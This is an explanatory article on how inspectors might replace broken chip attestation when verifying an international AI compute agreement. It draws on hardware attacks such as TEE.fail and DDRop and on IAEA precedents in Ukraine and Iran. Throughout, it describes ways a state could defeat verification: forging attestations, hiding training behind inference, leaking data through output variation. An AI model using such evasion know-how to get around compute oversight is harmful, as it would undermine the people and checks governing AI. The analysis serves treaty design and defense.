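# On-site inspection as a replacement for failed hardware or cryptographic checks on AI compute

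## What a failed verification layer is, and why inspectors are proposed as the replacement

On-site inspection means sending people into a facility to check whether its owner is keeping to an agreement. Inspectors have done this for decades at nuclear plants, chemical works and missile factories. Researchers who study how states might limit artificial intelligence (AI) now consider it for data centers too, both as a check in its own right and as a fallback when a hardware check turns out to be broken. No such agreement on AI is in force between states, so arguments for and against the fallback rely on calculations, published proposals and the record of other treaties.

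Suppose two states have each promised not to train an AI model above a certain size. Neither trusts the other or wants foreign officials near its most valuable software. They settle on hardware attestation, in which each AI chip signs a statement about its identity, its settings or the software it runs, and the other state checks the signatures from abroad. The signatures check out for two years, until a university laboratory shows that it can forge them.

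Nothing changed in any data center that morning, and both states may have fully kept their promise. But a correct signature now proves only that somebody holds a working key. The flaw was probably there all along, so the two years of signatures already on file are also in doubt. The two states have lost a verification layer, which is one of several sets of checks, each of which should show compliance on its own. The loss removes evidence of compliance without adding any evidence of a violation. One remedy is a surge inspection, a rapid and temporary increase in the number, length or depth of on-site inspections.

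### What there is to check

AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors for the heavy arithmetic behind large models. They sit in data centers, the buildings that house computer systems of all kinds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centers worldwide and think only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Training is the long computation that produces a model from data, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. "Compute" refers both to the chips and to the amount of calculation they do.

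Most proposals exempt small users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, sets the threshold at thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Above that threshold, owners would have to declare which chips they have and what they use them for, and a verifier would have to establish that the declarations are true and complete.

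Each half of that job involves two kinds of violation. A developer may declare a computation it didn't run, or honestly declare one that breaks the rules. A violator can also run unreported work on chips in a known data center, or keep a secret data center. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator picks the least risky route, so a regime's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance of catching the kind it detects least well.

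Certificates signed by chips could help with declared work and with unreported work in known data centers. They would not help with a hidden data center, because its unregistered chips would not send certificates to anyone. One proposed on-chip solution is tamper-proof chips that lock themselves to prevent forbidden work, but it faces major technical obstacles.

### How attestation works, and how it broke

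Attestation is part of confidential computing, a commercial technology originally meant to let customers rent cloud servers without the cloud company seeing their data. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. The customer needs proof that this protection is on.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's version, describes how a graphics processor (GPU, the usual kind of AI chip) supplies that proof. Each GPU carries a secret identity key in its hardware, with a matching certificate that marks it as a genuine NVIDIA product. At start-up, code that nobody can alter loads and authenticates the firmware. The chip derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of that firmware, and uses the key to sign a report. The other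 party validates the signature and compares the reported firmware and driver with the versions it expects. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

A GPU also depends on its server's central processor (CPU), which is typically made by Intel or AMD. On an Intel machine, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the remote party checks a signed statement from the CPU together with the GPU's report. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal for trusted computers in general as a certificate, with a negligible chance of forgery, that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. That guarantee depends on the signing key staying secret.

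In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack that obtained attestation keys from Intel machines whose security status was fully up to date (*TEE.fail*, 2026). With those keys, they could sign any attestation they liked. They also ran work on unprotected GPUs while passing NVIDIA's check, and passed off a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) noted that the disclosure came only weeks after two other attacks on the same family of protections. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reported the assessment that after such an attack the Intel, AMD and NVIDIA protections "can no longer be trusted".

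The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their products promise to stop. A company renting servers from a reputable cloud provider may be able to accept that risk, but two rival states cannot, because the state whose conduct is in question has physical access to the machines. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors with a microcode update, the usual way of correcting a processor after sale. In September 2026, *DDRop*, a paper by another group (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed a further attack that forges attestations on Intel's system and requires only one brief visit to the server and $159 worth of parts.

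Both results concern commercial products that no state relies on to verify a treaty. Chuang and colleagues report that some services that had trusted attestation alone are responding by adding checks that the hardware is physically in a secure cloud facility, which bears on who can tamper with it. Between states, someone from outside would have to visit the site to check this.

### What is left after a break

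Baker and colleagues list three ways to deal with a flaw in hardware that a verifier depends on: revoke the compromised keys, stop using the vulnerable hardware, or switch to verification methods that do not depend on it. Revocation works when a few keys have been stolen, but it helps much less when anyone who owns a machine can extract another. Stopping use of the hardware means switching off chips that a state wants to use, at great economic cost.

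Replacing the chips is slow as well as expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s, about the number of data center GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023 by one estimate, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each, and shipments have grown since. Scher and Thiergart allow at least two years to develop chips with better security. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats a longer estimate for on-chip governance features of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years until enough of the world's chips have them. A surge of inspectors would have to fill in for about that long, or until something else could replace them.

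The obvious substitute for a failed layer is the rest of the verification system. Baker and colleagues define a layer as a group of similar mechanisms that together deal with every route to a violation, declared or undeclared. They identify six candidate layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips keep signed records of their own activity | Severe security problems; flawed chips may need replacing |
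| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted machines repeat parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
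| Interviews of personnel | Verifiers question employees and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence activities | States' own agencies collect evidence | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify |

In the same paper, routine inspection supports other measures and is not one of the six layers. Inspectors make random visits to look for tampering with chips or sensor enclosures, and visits to confirm that chips are where the records place them. Inspections to find hidden clusters of chips are among fifteen "supplementary" mechanisms, which Baker and colleagues rank lower because each is very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. The layer closest to inspection is staff interviews. Replacing attestation with a surge of inspections would therefore put a supporting activity in the place of a whole layer.

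If the layers are "largely independent", losing one should leave the other five working, but only in a full system, which nobody has built. Baker and colleagues expect both the on-chip and the off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear. Ansari, writing from the engineering side, similarly concludes that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. An agreement signed in the next few years might have one working technical layer and little to back it up, and calls for inspectors would be strongest under those conditions.

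### Kinds of inspection

Most of the precedent comes from two agencies. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. The agency refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council.

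The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) with a field staff of about 100. It inspects weapons-related sites and chemical plants, and investigates alleged uses of chemical weapons.

A routine inspection checks a state's declarations at declared sites and implies no accusation. The OPCW, for example, makes routine visits to industrial plants that handle chemicals with both peaceful and prohibited uses, according to the American Chemical Society. A short-notice inspection gives the host little warning, and so little time to move or hide anything.

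Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member state the right to request a challenge inspection of another member it suspects of violating the treaty. Inspectors may go at short notice to any location in the suspected state, declared or not. The IAEA's counterpart is the special inspection, which the agency may seek in addition to routine inspections when the information from a state is inadequate.

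Continuous presence means that inspectors stay at the site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

A surge of inspections after an attestation system breaks does not match any of these exactly. It would need the speed of a challenge inspection, but the inspectors would have no allegation to investigate, because a flaw in a chip simultaneously casts the same doubt on every state that uses it. A surge would therefore serve the same purpose as routine inspection, but its scale may be closer to that of continuous presence, since a data center can start a forbidden training run the day after it passes inspection.

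### Two positions on what inspectors can carry

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about physical access. They concede that many of the best technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as inspections of data centers, "can often substitute for these technical approaches". Their best example is checking where chips are located. States would declare their data centers, inspectors would confirm a random sample of the chips, and cameras would monitor for removals. They think such a system could start almost immediately, whereas a secure on-chip location check is at least two years away. The drawback is political, because states would have to let the inspectors in.

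Scher and Thiergart are less confident about showing that known chips are not running a large training job. Repeating parts of the declared work requires computers that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order", so the word "often" matters. They are also discussing methods that are not ready yet, and a government that knows this can build an inspection system in advance. A surge of inspections allows less time to prepare, because it has to replace a method that everyone was relying on until it failed.

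Andersson Sundén and colleagues start instead from the treaty record. Using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, they found that inspectors who work for an international organization use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other. They therefore propose continuous monitoring of AI compute as the primary layer, with on-site inspection as the backstop. Inspectors would visit when the monitoring showed an anomaly or a state asked them to, and would visit the largest sites routinely. The evidence is fairly thin for such a large recommendation. The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and a count of treaty provisions shows what negotiators agreed to but not whether it worked.

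The design would still provide some monitoring if an attestation were forged, because it would also draw on power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reporting by operators. But these signals are coarse. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing.

The two positions are compatible while the monitoring works, but they have different implications when it fails. If inspections depend on alarms from the monitoring, then losing it removes much of the guidance on where to send inspectors, just when every large data center needs a visit. Scher and Thiergart's view implies that enough access could still make up much of the loss. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' view implies that an inspectorate would normally be staffed and organized as a backstop, and would have to take over the primary layer's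 work at short notice.

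## Which lost checks inspectors can replace

How much of that work inspectors could take over depends on what the attestation had certified. A full system might have covered seven things: where the chips are, how many there are, whether anyone has tampered with them, whether fast links connect them for a large training run, what they are computing now, what they computed last month, and which model they are running. Most of the difficulty arises because inspectors can physically examine chips and cables but not computations.

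### Where the chips are, and how many

Inspectors are best at replacing checks on a site's chip inventory. They can compare a random sample of chips with the owner's list of serial numbers and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors monitor the gates where equipment enters and leaves, as they did under the START nuclear arms treaty. Inspectors also have to establish that the building has no other rooms full of chips. Baker and colleagues point to the IAEA, whose inspectors check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. Inspectors sent in after other checks failed would be too late to do this at most sites, because the data centers would already be built.

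The serial number on a casing is only a label, so a state could relabel chips. It could also show the same chips at two sites on different days, although visiting both sites on the same day makes that much harder. A chip can also report its identity electronically, signed with its built-in key, but the break has put those signatures in doubt.

Chips that never appeared on any list are a larger gap. Scher and Thiergart do not expect searches for secret data centers to help much, because AI chips have no distinctive physical features and look like other computers from a distance. They prefer to track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, but millions of chips left those plants before anyone kept a register. Attestation did not help find hidden chips either, so inspectors are still a good replacement for the checks it did perform.

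### Whether anyone has tampered with the chips

Attestation reports which firmware a chip loaded at start-up. Inspectors cannot see firmware by looking at a chip, and the chip's own report may be unreliable because, as Baker and colleagues note, malicious firmware might hide its malicious properties. Inspectors can check the hardware around the chip for added circuit boards and opened enclosures, and fit seals that show any later opening.

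Technicians can check the chip itself in a laboratory by stripping it layer by layer, scanning each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the result with the declared design. A chip may have up to 100 layers. The method destroys the chip and requires the designer to disclose the design. Baker and colleagues propose it for a random sample of chips and class it among the more ambitious options.

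A seal fitted during a surge can reveal only later tampering. The DDRop attack needed one brief visit to a server, so if someone copied a key and removed the equipment before the seal was fitted, the server may look untouched. Inspectors can therefore replace this check only in part, mostly by detecting future tampering.

### Whether the chips are linked for a large training run

This is the most promising check for a surge, because much of it comes down to looking at cables.

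Developers train a large model by splitting the data among many groups of chips, which must exchange gradients (corrections to every number in the model) after each step. A finished model that answers users needs no such exchange, because each group just takes in text and sends out text. To exploit this difference, Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into "pods" of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything outside it. Inspectors would trace the cables, confirm that the slow link is the only one out of the pod, and leave a camera behind, without needing to see any code.

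The calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters of two bytes each, and each training step took about 6.2 seconds. A token is a fragment of a word, and 17 bits are enough to identify one.

- Training: 405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second, in each direction, for each pod.
- Answering users: 5,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, scaled up to 128 chips, × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second.

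Training thus needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. A cheat could reduce this with methods from distributed-training research that exchange gradients less often and in compressed form. Scher and Thiergart allow for a hundredfold reduction from each, which brings the requirement down to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which leaves enough bandwidth for text and would slow even this more efficient training about a hundredfold. Splitting the model across pods, so that each holds a few layers, would also be too slow. In their example, the cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's actual training.

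Under the cap, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let the operator switch to a fast link occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. This probably creates only a small loophole for training across pods, because at Llama's pace about 28,000 training steps would fit between two uses of the fast link. In the experiments they cite, a model with 150 million parameters trained adequately with 500 steps between exchanges, but one with 1.1 billion did worse at 500 than at 125.

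These figures date from 2024, and Scher and Thiergart call their adjustment for distributed training a large source of error. A hidden radio link could also bypass the cap. One as fast as a 5G phone might be enough for some distributed training, so each pod may need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A change in training methods would be harder to deal with. If most of the computing goes into generating material for a model to learn from, the pods can do that part at full speed under the cap. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, works partly this way, and developers now use it heavily. A cap also hinders permitted work with images and video.

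The idea is useful for a surge because it can start with crude methods. Scher and Thiergart expect purpose-built switches to take up to two years, but note that plugging and unplugging cables would work in the meantime.

### What the chips are computing now

Inspectors could read the code, which requires almost no new technology, but the owner would have to reveal some of its most closely guarded secrets. Even then, inspectors may not be able to tell whether the code they are shown is the code running on the chips.

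Electricity meters reveal much less sensitive information, but inspectors also learn less from them. Baker and colleagues explain that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from outside. Depending on the workload and the software, a chip may run at less than 1 percent of its theoretical speed or at around 90 percent, and its power draw does not closely follow its speed. A few standard meters can cover a whole building, while precise readings for each chip could require thousands of devices built into the servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. A state could also disguise training as inference. Scher and Thiergart estimate that making training about 20 percent slower might be enough, a slowdown that a government could easily tolerate.

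They suggest combining the two methods. An inspector reads the code once, while the machines run a permitted job, and records the power draw and network traffic. Later the inspector watches only the meters, and asks to see the code again if the readings drift from that baseline. This would suit a surge, because one visit would remain useful after the inspectors had left. But the baseline is only as reliable as the inspector's knowledge of what was running when it was taken. Without attestation, which could have supplied that knowledge, inspectors would have to watch the operator wipe the machines and reload the software, and hope that the underlying firmware had not been tampered with.

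### What the chips computed last month

Enriching uranium leaves microscopic particles on floors, pipes and walls. Nuclear inspectors wipe these surfaces with a cloth, sometimes long after enrichment has stopped, and a laboratory measures the mix of isotopes in the particles. A host who scrubs the building can still miss some particles.

Past use is the hardest thing to recover, because a finished training run need not leave anything comparable. The chips look the same and go on to the next job. The product is a file, which the owner can copy to a disk, carry out of the building and delete from the servers. Electricity bills, purchase records and staff memories remain, but a bill shows only that the chips were heavily used last month, not what they ran.

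Since there is no residue to find, inspectors have to ask the owner to show what the chips were doing instead of prohibited work, which is called compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner can prove how 90 percent of them were used, the remaining 720,000 are equivalent to 1,000 chips running all month. Whether that is enough for a violation depends on the limit in the agreement.

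Owners can easily misreport some of the computation their chips perform. Chips often repeat calculations during training because repeating them is quicker than fetching a stored result. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an owner declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Repeated calculations could innocently explain the difference, but a dishonest owner could give the same explanation to hide secret work.

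#### How re-execution works

The owner needs more than a list of jobs to prove what a chip-hour was used for. Re-execution tests the list by rerunning parts of the listed work.

1. During training, the owner saves the code, the data, the random starting values and regular checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model.
2. The owner sends the verifier a hash of these records. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so the owner cannot rewrite the story later.
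3. The verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random.
4. The owner loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair, with the code and data for that stretch, into a computer cluster that both sides trust.
5. The cluster repeats the stretch and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
6. The cluster reports only whether they match, and the owner's secrets stay inside.

For inference, the cluster would instead repeat a random sample of answers to users.

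A match shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but not that the owner did the work at the time. Baker and colleagues describe several possible forgeries. An owner could join pieces of different training runs, so that only the few joins are false and a random sample would probably miss them. The "training" code could also contain the finished answer and copy it into place. In response, verifiers can require a random order for the data and test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it has just seen, as a genuine one should. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defenses. A random order is also impossible where the model generates its own training data as it goes, so reinforcement learning is again the difficult case.

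The other obstacle is the cluster, which a surge team could not build in the week after a break. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies, guards and runs the machines, while the owner controls the room around them, blocks outside communication and checks everyone who leaves. If the verifier does not trust the owner's brand of chip, either the owner has to convert the code to run on a different one, or the verifier has to imitate the chip in software, which one of their interviewees put at roughly 10,000 times the cost. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the open challenges.

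Honest results may also fail to match their recomputed versions, because chips can round numbers slightly differently between runs, though this problem is shrinking. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, report that inference is already reproducible bit for bit in many systems if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. The wider method of checking by recomputation is still under development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers that May, where the program included recomputation, analog sensors and confidential computing.

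All of this assumes that the owner kept the records. If an agreement did not require that, last month's data may be gone, and inspectors would then be unable to tell an honest owner from a guilty one.

Interviews are then the main way to learn about past activity. Large projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 named by Google DeepMind for Gemini. Somebody who worked on a secret run may reveal it by accident or contradict a colleague. A state can respond by using a small, carefully vetted group, and as AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will have anything to reveal.

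### Which model is running

Suppose the agreement allows states to deploy only models that have passed a safety test. Attestation would compare a hash of the tested model with a hash of the one in use. Inspectors could attend the test, record the hash and compute it again later from the files in the data center. If the public can use the model, inspectors could also ask it the test questions and check whether it performs as it did before.

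The files on a disk may differ from those loaded on the chips, and an operator could switch models after the visit. Regenerating a random sample of logged answers is a stronger test, since a different model would rarely produce the same text throughout. This again requires the trusted cluster, and it covers only the answers that the owner logged, so it would miss a second model that a state runs for its own purposes.

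| What the lost check certified | What inspectors could do instead | How a state could defeat it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where declared chips are | Visit, confirm a random sample, leave cameras | Show the same chips at two sites | Good |
| How many there are | Count, compare serial numbers, monitor the gates | False labels, hidden rooms | Good |
| That nobody has tampered with them | Examine servers, fit seals, take some chips apart | Tamper before the seals go on, or only in firmware | Partial |
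| That they are not linked for large training runs | Trace cables, cap bandwidth between pods | Hidden links, or training that needs little exchange | Good for conventional training, otherwise partial |
| What they are computing now | Read code, meter power against a baseline | Show false code, disguise the power draw | Partial |
| What they computed last month, with full records | Re-execute samples, account for chip-hours, interview staff | Forge records, hide work in the margins | Partial, and only with a trusted cluster |
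| What they computed last month, without records | Interview staff, read electricity bills | Use a small, loyal team | None for the computation itself |
| Which model is running | Compare hashes, repeat tests, re-execute logged answers | Switch models, leave answers out of the log | Partial |

These ratings are judgments based on published proposals, since nobody has yet tried such inspections on a state that was determined to cheat.

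### Evidence that inherits the fault

The ratings also assume that the inspectors' evidence does not come from the broken part. A simple test is whether the inspection would have had a different result if the signatures had been false. An inspector who visits a data center and reads logs signed by the broken chips fails this test, and the other state could have read the same logs without sending anyone.

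Several less obvious sources have the same weakness. An owner who controls a chip's firmware may also be able to control the counters that record how much work the chip has done. A list of chip identities read over the network relies on the compromised keys. An operator's monitoring screen shows whatever the operator's software sends it.

The same fault can also undermine re-execution. Baker and colleagues suggest making forgeries harder by checking the repeated run against values that the original chips logged securely, but this doesn't help if the logging was insecure. They also give two options for repeating the run, a trusted cluster or confidential computing on ordinary machines. If confidential computing has failed, only the cluster is left. The cluster could still use the same type of chip, because the attacks of 2025 and 2026 required physical access to the server, and the verifier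 guards the machines in a trusted cluster.

Compute accounting needs an independent record of how long the chips ran. Inspectors can compare the declared jobs with last month's power use if electricity meters outside the owner's control recorded it. If the signed log is the only record of running time, the declared jobs and the running time they are checked against come from the same doubtful source.

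Counting chips, tracing cables, reading the inspectors' own meters and talking to staff all pass the test. The signed logs can still be useful alongside these methods, because inspectors can treat them as statements by the owner. To go undetected, a false statement has to agree with the power readings, the cabling and what a few hundred employees remember.

### Network taps that inspectors could install

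Inspectors could also bring a new instrument. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits on every link between a data center and the outside world and hashes the data that passes through. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner stores the data. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the owner has to take the matching data to a secure facility, where re-running the declared work shows whether it explains the traffic. The verifier doesn't need to check every record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

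The design does not need a processor that both states trust, which matters once hardware checks have failed. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing for the conclusion that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. In their device, each side relies on its own processors and checks what the other's equipment sends through passive optical splitters, which copy a light signal without computing anything. The device also overwrites the parts of each message header that could carry a hidden code, using random numbers to which both sides contribute so that neither can choose them.

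The taps would fit existing data centers with 100,000 chips or more. They would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the data center, but they would not stop the computation itself. For now, an owner could still leak a lot of data by hiding it in the slight variations that occur in a model's answers for innocent reasons. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference fully reproducible would prevent most of this leakage.

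Taps would also add to the inspectors' work. The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the tapped links, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to ensure this. Somebody would have to keep searching for radio transmitters, extra fibers and signals sent along the power lines. The design also requires a facility for re-execution.

So far the device is a design, part of which Cankaya and colleagues have simulated in software at about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second, but other researchers have built similar traffic-cleaning equipment that runs at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya has since written that less invasive ways of capturing the evidence seem promising, and that zero-knowledge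 proofs, which let an owner prove a claim about data without revealing the data, could be practical sooner than expected.

If states had such taps in storage when attestation failed, inspectors could install them during the first visits and rely less on reading code afterwards. The taps would only record activity from the day they were installed, so activity in the months before would remain as doubtful as the signatures that covered it.

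## What happened when nuclear inspectors lost their cameras, seals or data links

The IAEA has often had to work without instruments it relied on, though no agency has had to send inspectors after a chip's signatures failed. According to the American Nuclear Society, the IAEA has 24,800 seals in place and 1,563 cameras connected to nuclear facilities, and it monitors 137 facilities remotely. It has lost such equipment because of accidents and war, and because a government removed the cameras.

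### How the IAEA handles a broken seal

The IAEA's basic method is accountancy, which the IAEA Bulletin (1999) compares to financial accounting. The operator of a plant keeps records of its uranium and plutonium, the state reports the totals, and inspectors count and measure the material to check them. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If inspectors measured a container in March and its seal is intact in June, they don't need to measure it again. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

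A broken seal ends the record for that container. The cause may be theft or a forklift accident, and under the definitions in the IAEA safeguards glossary, the break alone does not show that anyone has removed material. The state has to report it by the fastest means available. Inspectors then settle the question by checking the material itself. They count the items, compare them with the operator's records, and measure the radiation from some of them to determine what is inside without opening them. If the figures match, the inspectors fit a new seal and the record starts again from that day.

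The new measurement shows that the material is there now, but not where it was last week. This rarely matters for uranium, because the violation inspectors fear most is someone taking it to make a bomb, and that uranium would be missing from the container.

The glossary also covers the nuclear equivalent of a leaked signing key, which is the compromise of a component on which a device's security depends. After such a compromise, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the device's data or base its conclusions on them. By that standard, a verifier would disregard the signatures from a broken attestation system rather than give them less weight. Nuclear inspectors can be this strict because they can still measure the uranium.

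### Two devices for material that is hard to reach

Some material is very hard to measure again. Used reactor fuel usually spends its first years after removal in a pool of water, where it gives off a faint blue glow. Inspectors can look down through a special viewer and tell real fuel from a dummy. Operators later move much of the fuel into closed, thick-walled dry casks. Nobody can see inside, and reopening a cask is slow, expensive and hazardous.

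The IAEA therefore normally puts two independent surveillance systems on such material, so that no single fault or trick defeats both. These can be a seal and a camera, or two seals that work on different principles. One of the agency's seals is electronic, with a battery and a fiber-optic loop, and logs every opening. Another has no electronics, and inspectors recognize it by an identity number and the unique markings on its body. A flaw in the first type's encryption would not affect the second. If one system fails, the other preserves the record and the cask can stay shut.

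The agency also tries to catch problems while they can still be fixed. At some facilities, an automated system matches the operator's declared steps against data from the agency's instruments. The operator waits until the system signals that the record is complete before taking a step that may be irreversible, such as welding a canister shut.

Attestation reports from two companies' chips may not work as a paired system, because a single break can defeat both. A verifier might receive one signed report from an Intel processor and another from an NVIDIA GPU, but once Chuang and colleagues had Intel's keys, they could get past NVIDIA's check too. A network tap and an electricity meter would be a better pair, since they measure different things and neither needs the chip's key, although one dishonest contractor with access to both could still defeat them.

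Pairing checks matters most where inspectors are a poor substitute. If attestation of a chip's location fails, an inspector can go and look for the chip. If the record of what the chip computed fails, there may be no way to check the computation later, whereas a sealed nuclear cask can still be opened, even if doing so is expensive.

### Ukraine: the link fails but the equipment stays

Russian forces occupied the Chornobyl site on February 24, 2022, and Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, on March 4. Within days the IAEA said it had stopped receiving data from its monitoring systems at both sites. The connection to Zaporizhzhia failed again on May 30 and returned on June 12.

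Losing a data link is less serious than losing cameras or seals. The cameras and seals are still on site, and the agency's remote systems keep an internal recording as a backup. If the equipment keeps power and nobody interferes with it, inspectors can collect the missing data later. Someone still has to visit to service the equipment and check the fuel itself.

Russian troops left Chornobyl at the end of March, and an IAEA team went there in late April to restore the monitoring. The agency did not reach Zaporizhzhia until September 1, almost six months after the occupation began, when its director general, Rafael Grossi, led a mission through the front line. Some members of the mission stayed, and the agency began to rotate staff through the plant. In January 2023 it extended this continuous presence to Chornobyl and Ukraine's other nuclear power plants.

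The resident staff worked mainly on nuclear safety, and at Zaporizhzhia the occupiers restricted where they could go. Still, inspectors were able to resume checks on the fuel, and the agency said in its reports on Ukraine in 2022 and 2023 that it had found no indication of a proliferation concern. The months without access left questions about how the plant had been run, but much less doubt about the fuel, because a fuel assembly found in its pool in September was almost certainly not stolen in May.

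The case is better evidence about access than about dishonesty, because few people suspected either side of wanting to divert the fuel. It is also a poor guide to a broken attestation system, because the IAEA's cameras kept making a record it had reason to trust and only the delivery stopped. If a signing key has leaked, a backup copy of the signatures is no more trustworthy than the original.

### Iran: cameras removed, then inspectors shut out

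Iran's case is longer and much less encouraging. Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers and the European Union, Iran had accepted more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement requires. It stopped applying the extra measures on February 23, 2021. According to the IAEA (2022), Iran and the agency then agreed on a temporary arrangement in which the additional monitoring equipment would keep running, but its data would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors would get the data and recover continuity of knowledge for the period they had missed.

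This could work only if the recordings survived. Later in 2021, according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*, the IAEA found destroyed and damaged cameras among those Iran had taken down at a workshop in Karaj. The workshop made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA concluded that, because of the lost data, it could not fully recover its knowledge of how many rotor tubes and bellows, two key centrifuge parts, Iran had made since February 2021. It hoped that if Iran came back to the deal, inspectors could at least test whether Iran's declarations agreed with all the other information they had.

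The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centers have a similar weak point, because the owner stores the data. If the owner loses or destroys it, the verifier can tell from its hashes that something is missing but not what it was.

In June 2022 Iran went further and began removing the extra equipment. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that this included 27 cameras, but not about 40 others covered by the basic safeguards agreement. Grossi estimated that the agency had three or four weeks before it lost continuity of knowledge, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. In May 2023 the agency reported that it had reinstalled some cameras at centrifuge workshops in Isfahan, but these could not show what the workshops had made while the cameras were gone.

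#### What inspectors could still count

Inspectors kept their access to the enrichment plants for another three years. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, says its work in Iran involved hundreds of inspections and more than 1,000 person-days a year. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025) reports that before the attacks of June 2025 the agency had verified 125 full-sized cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), with more than 20,000 centrifuges in total, and was still measuring the enriched uranium.

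That work did not recover the history of centrifuge production. The IAEA (2025) considers it impossible to restore its continuity of knowledge of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

Inspectors could account for the uranium but not for the centrifuges. They had a good record of how much uranium there should be and where, but nobody had recorded the manufacture of centrifuges in unwatched workshops, so no list would show that one was missing. A centrifuge lasts for years, and one from such a workshop could be in any warehouse in the country. Counting every machine in the declared plants, however often, would not tell inspectors how many were elsewhere.

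#### From June 2025 to late 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on June 22. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement terminated in November.

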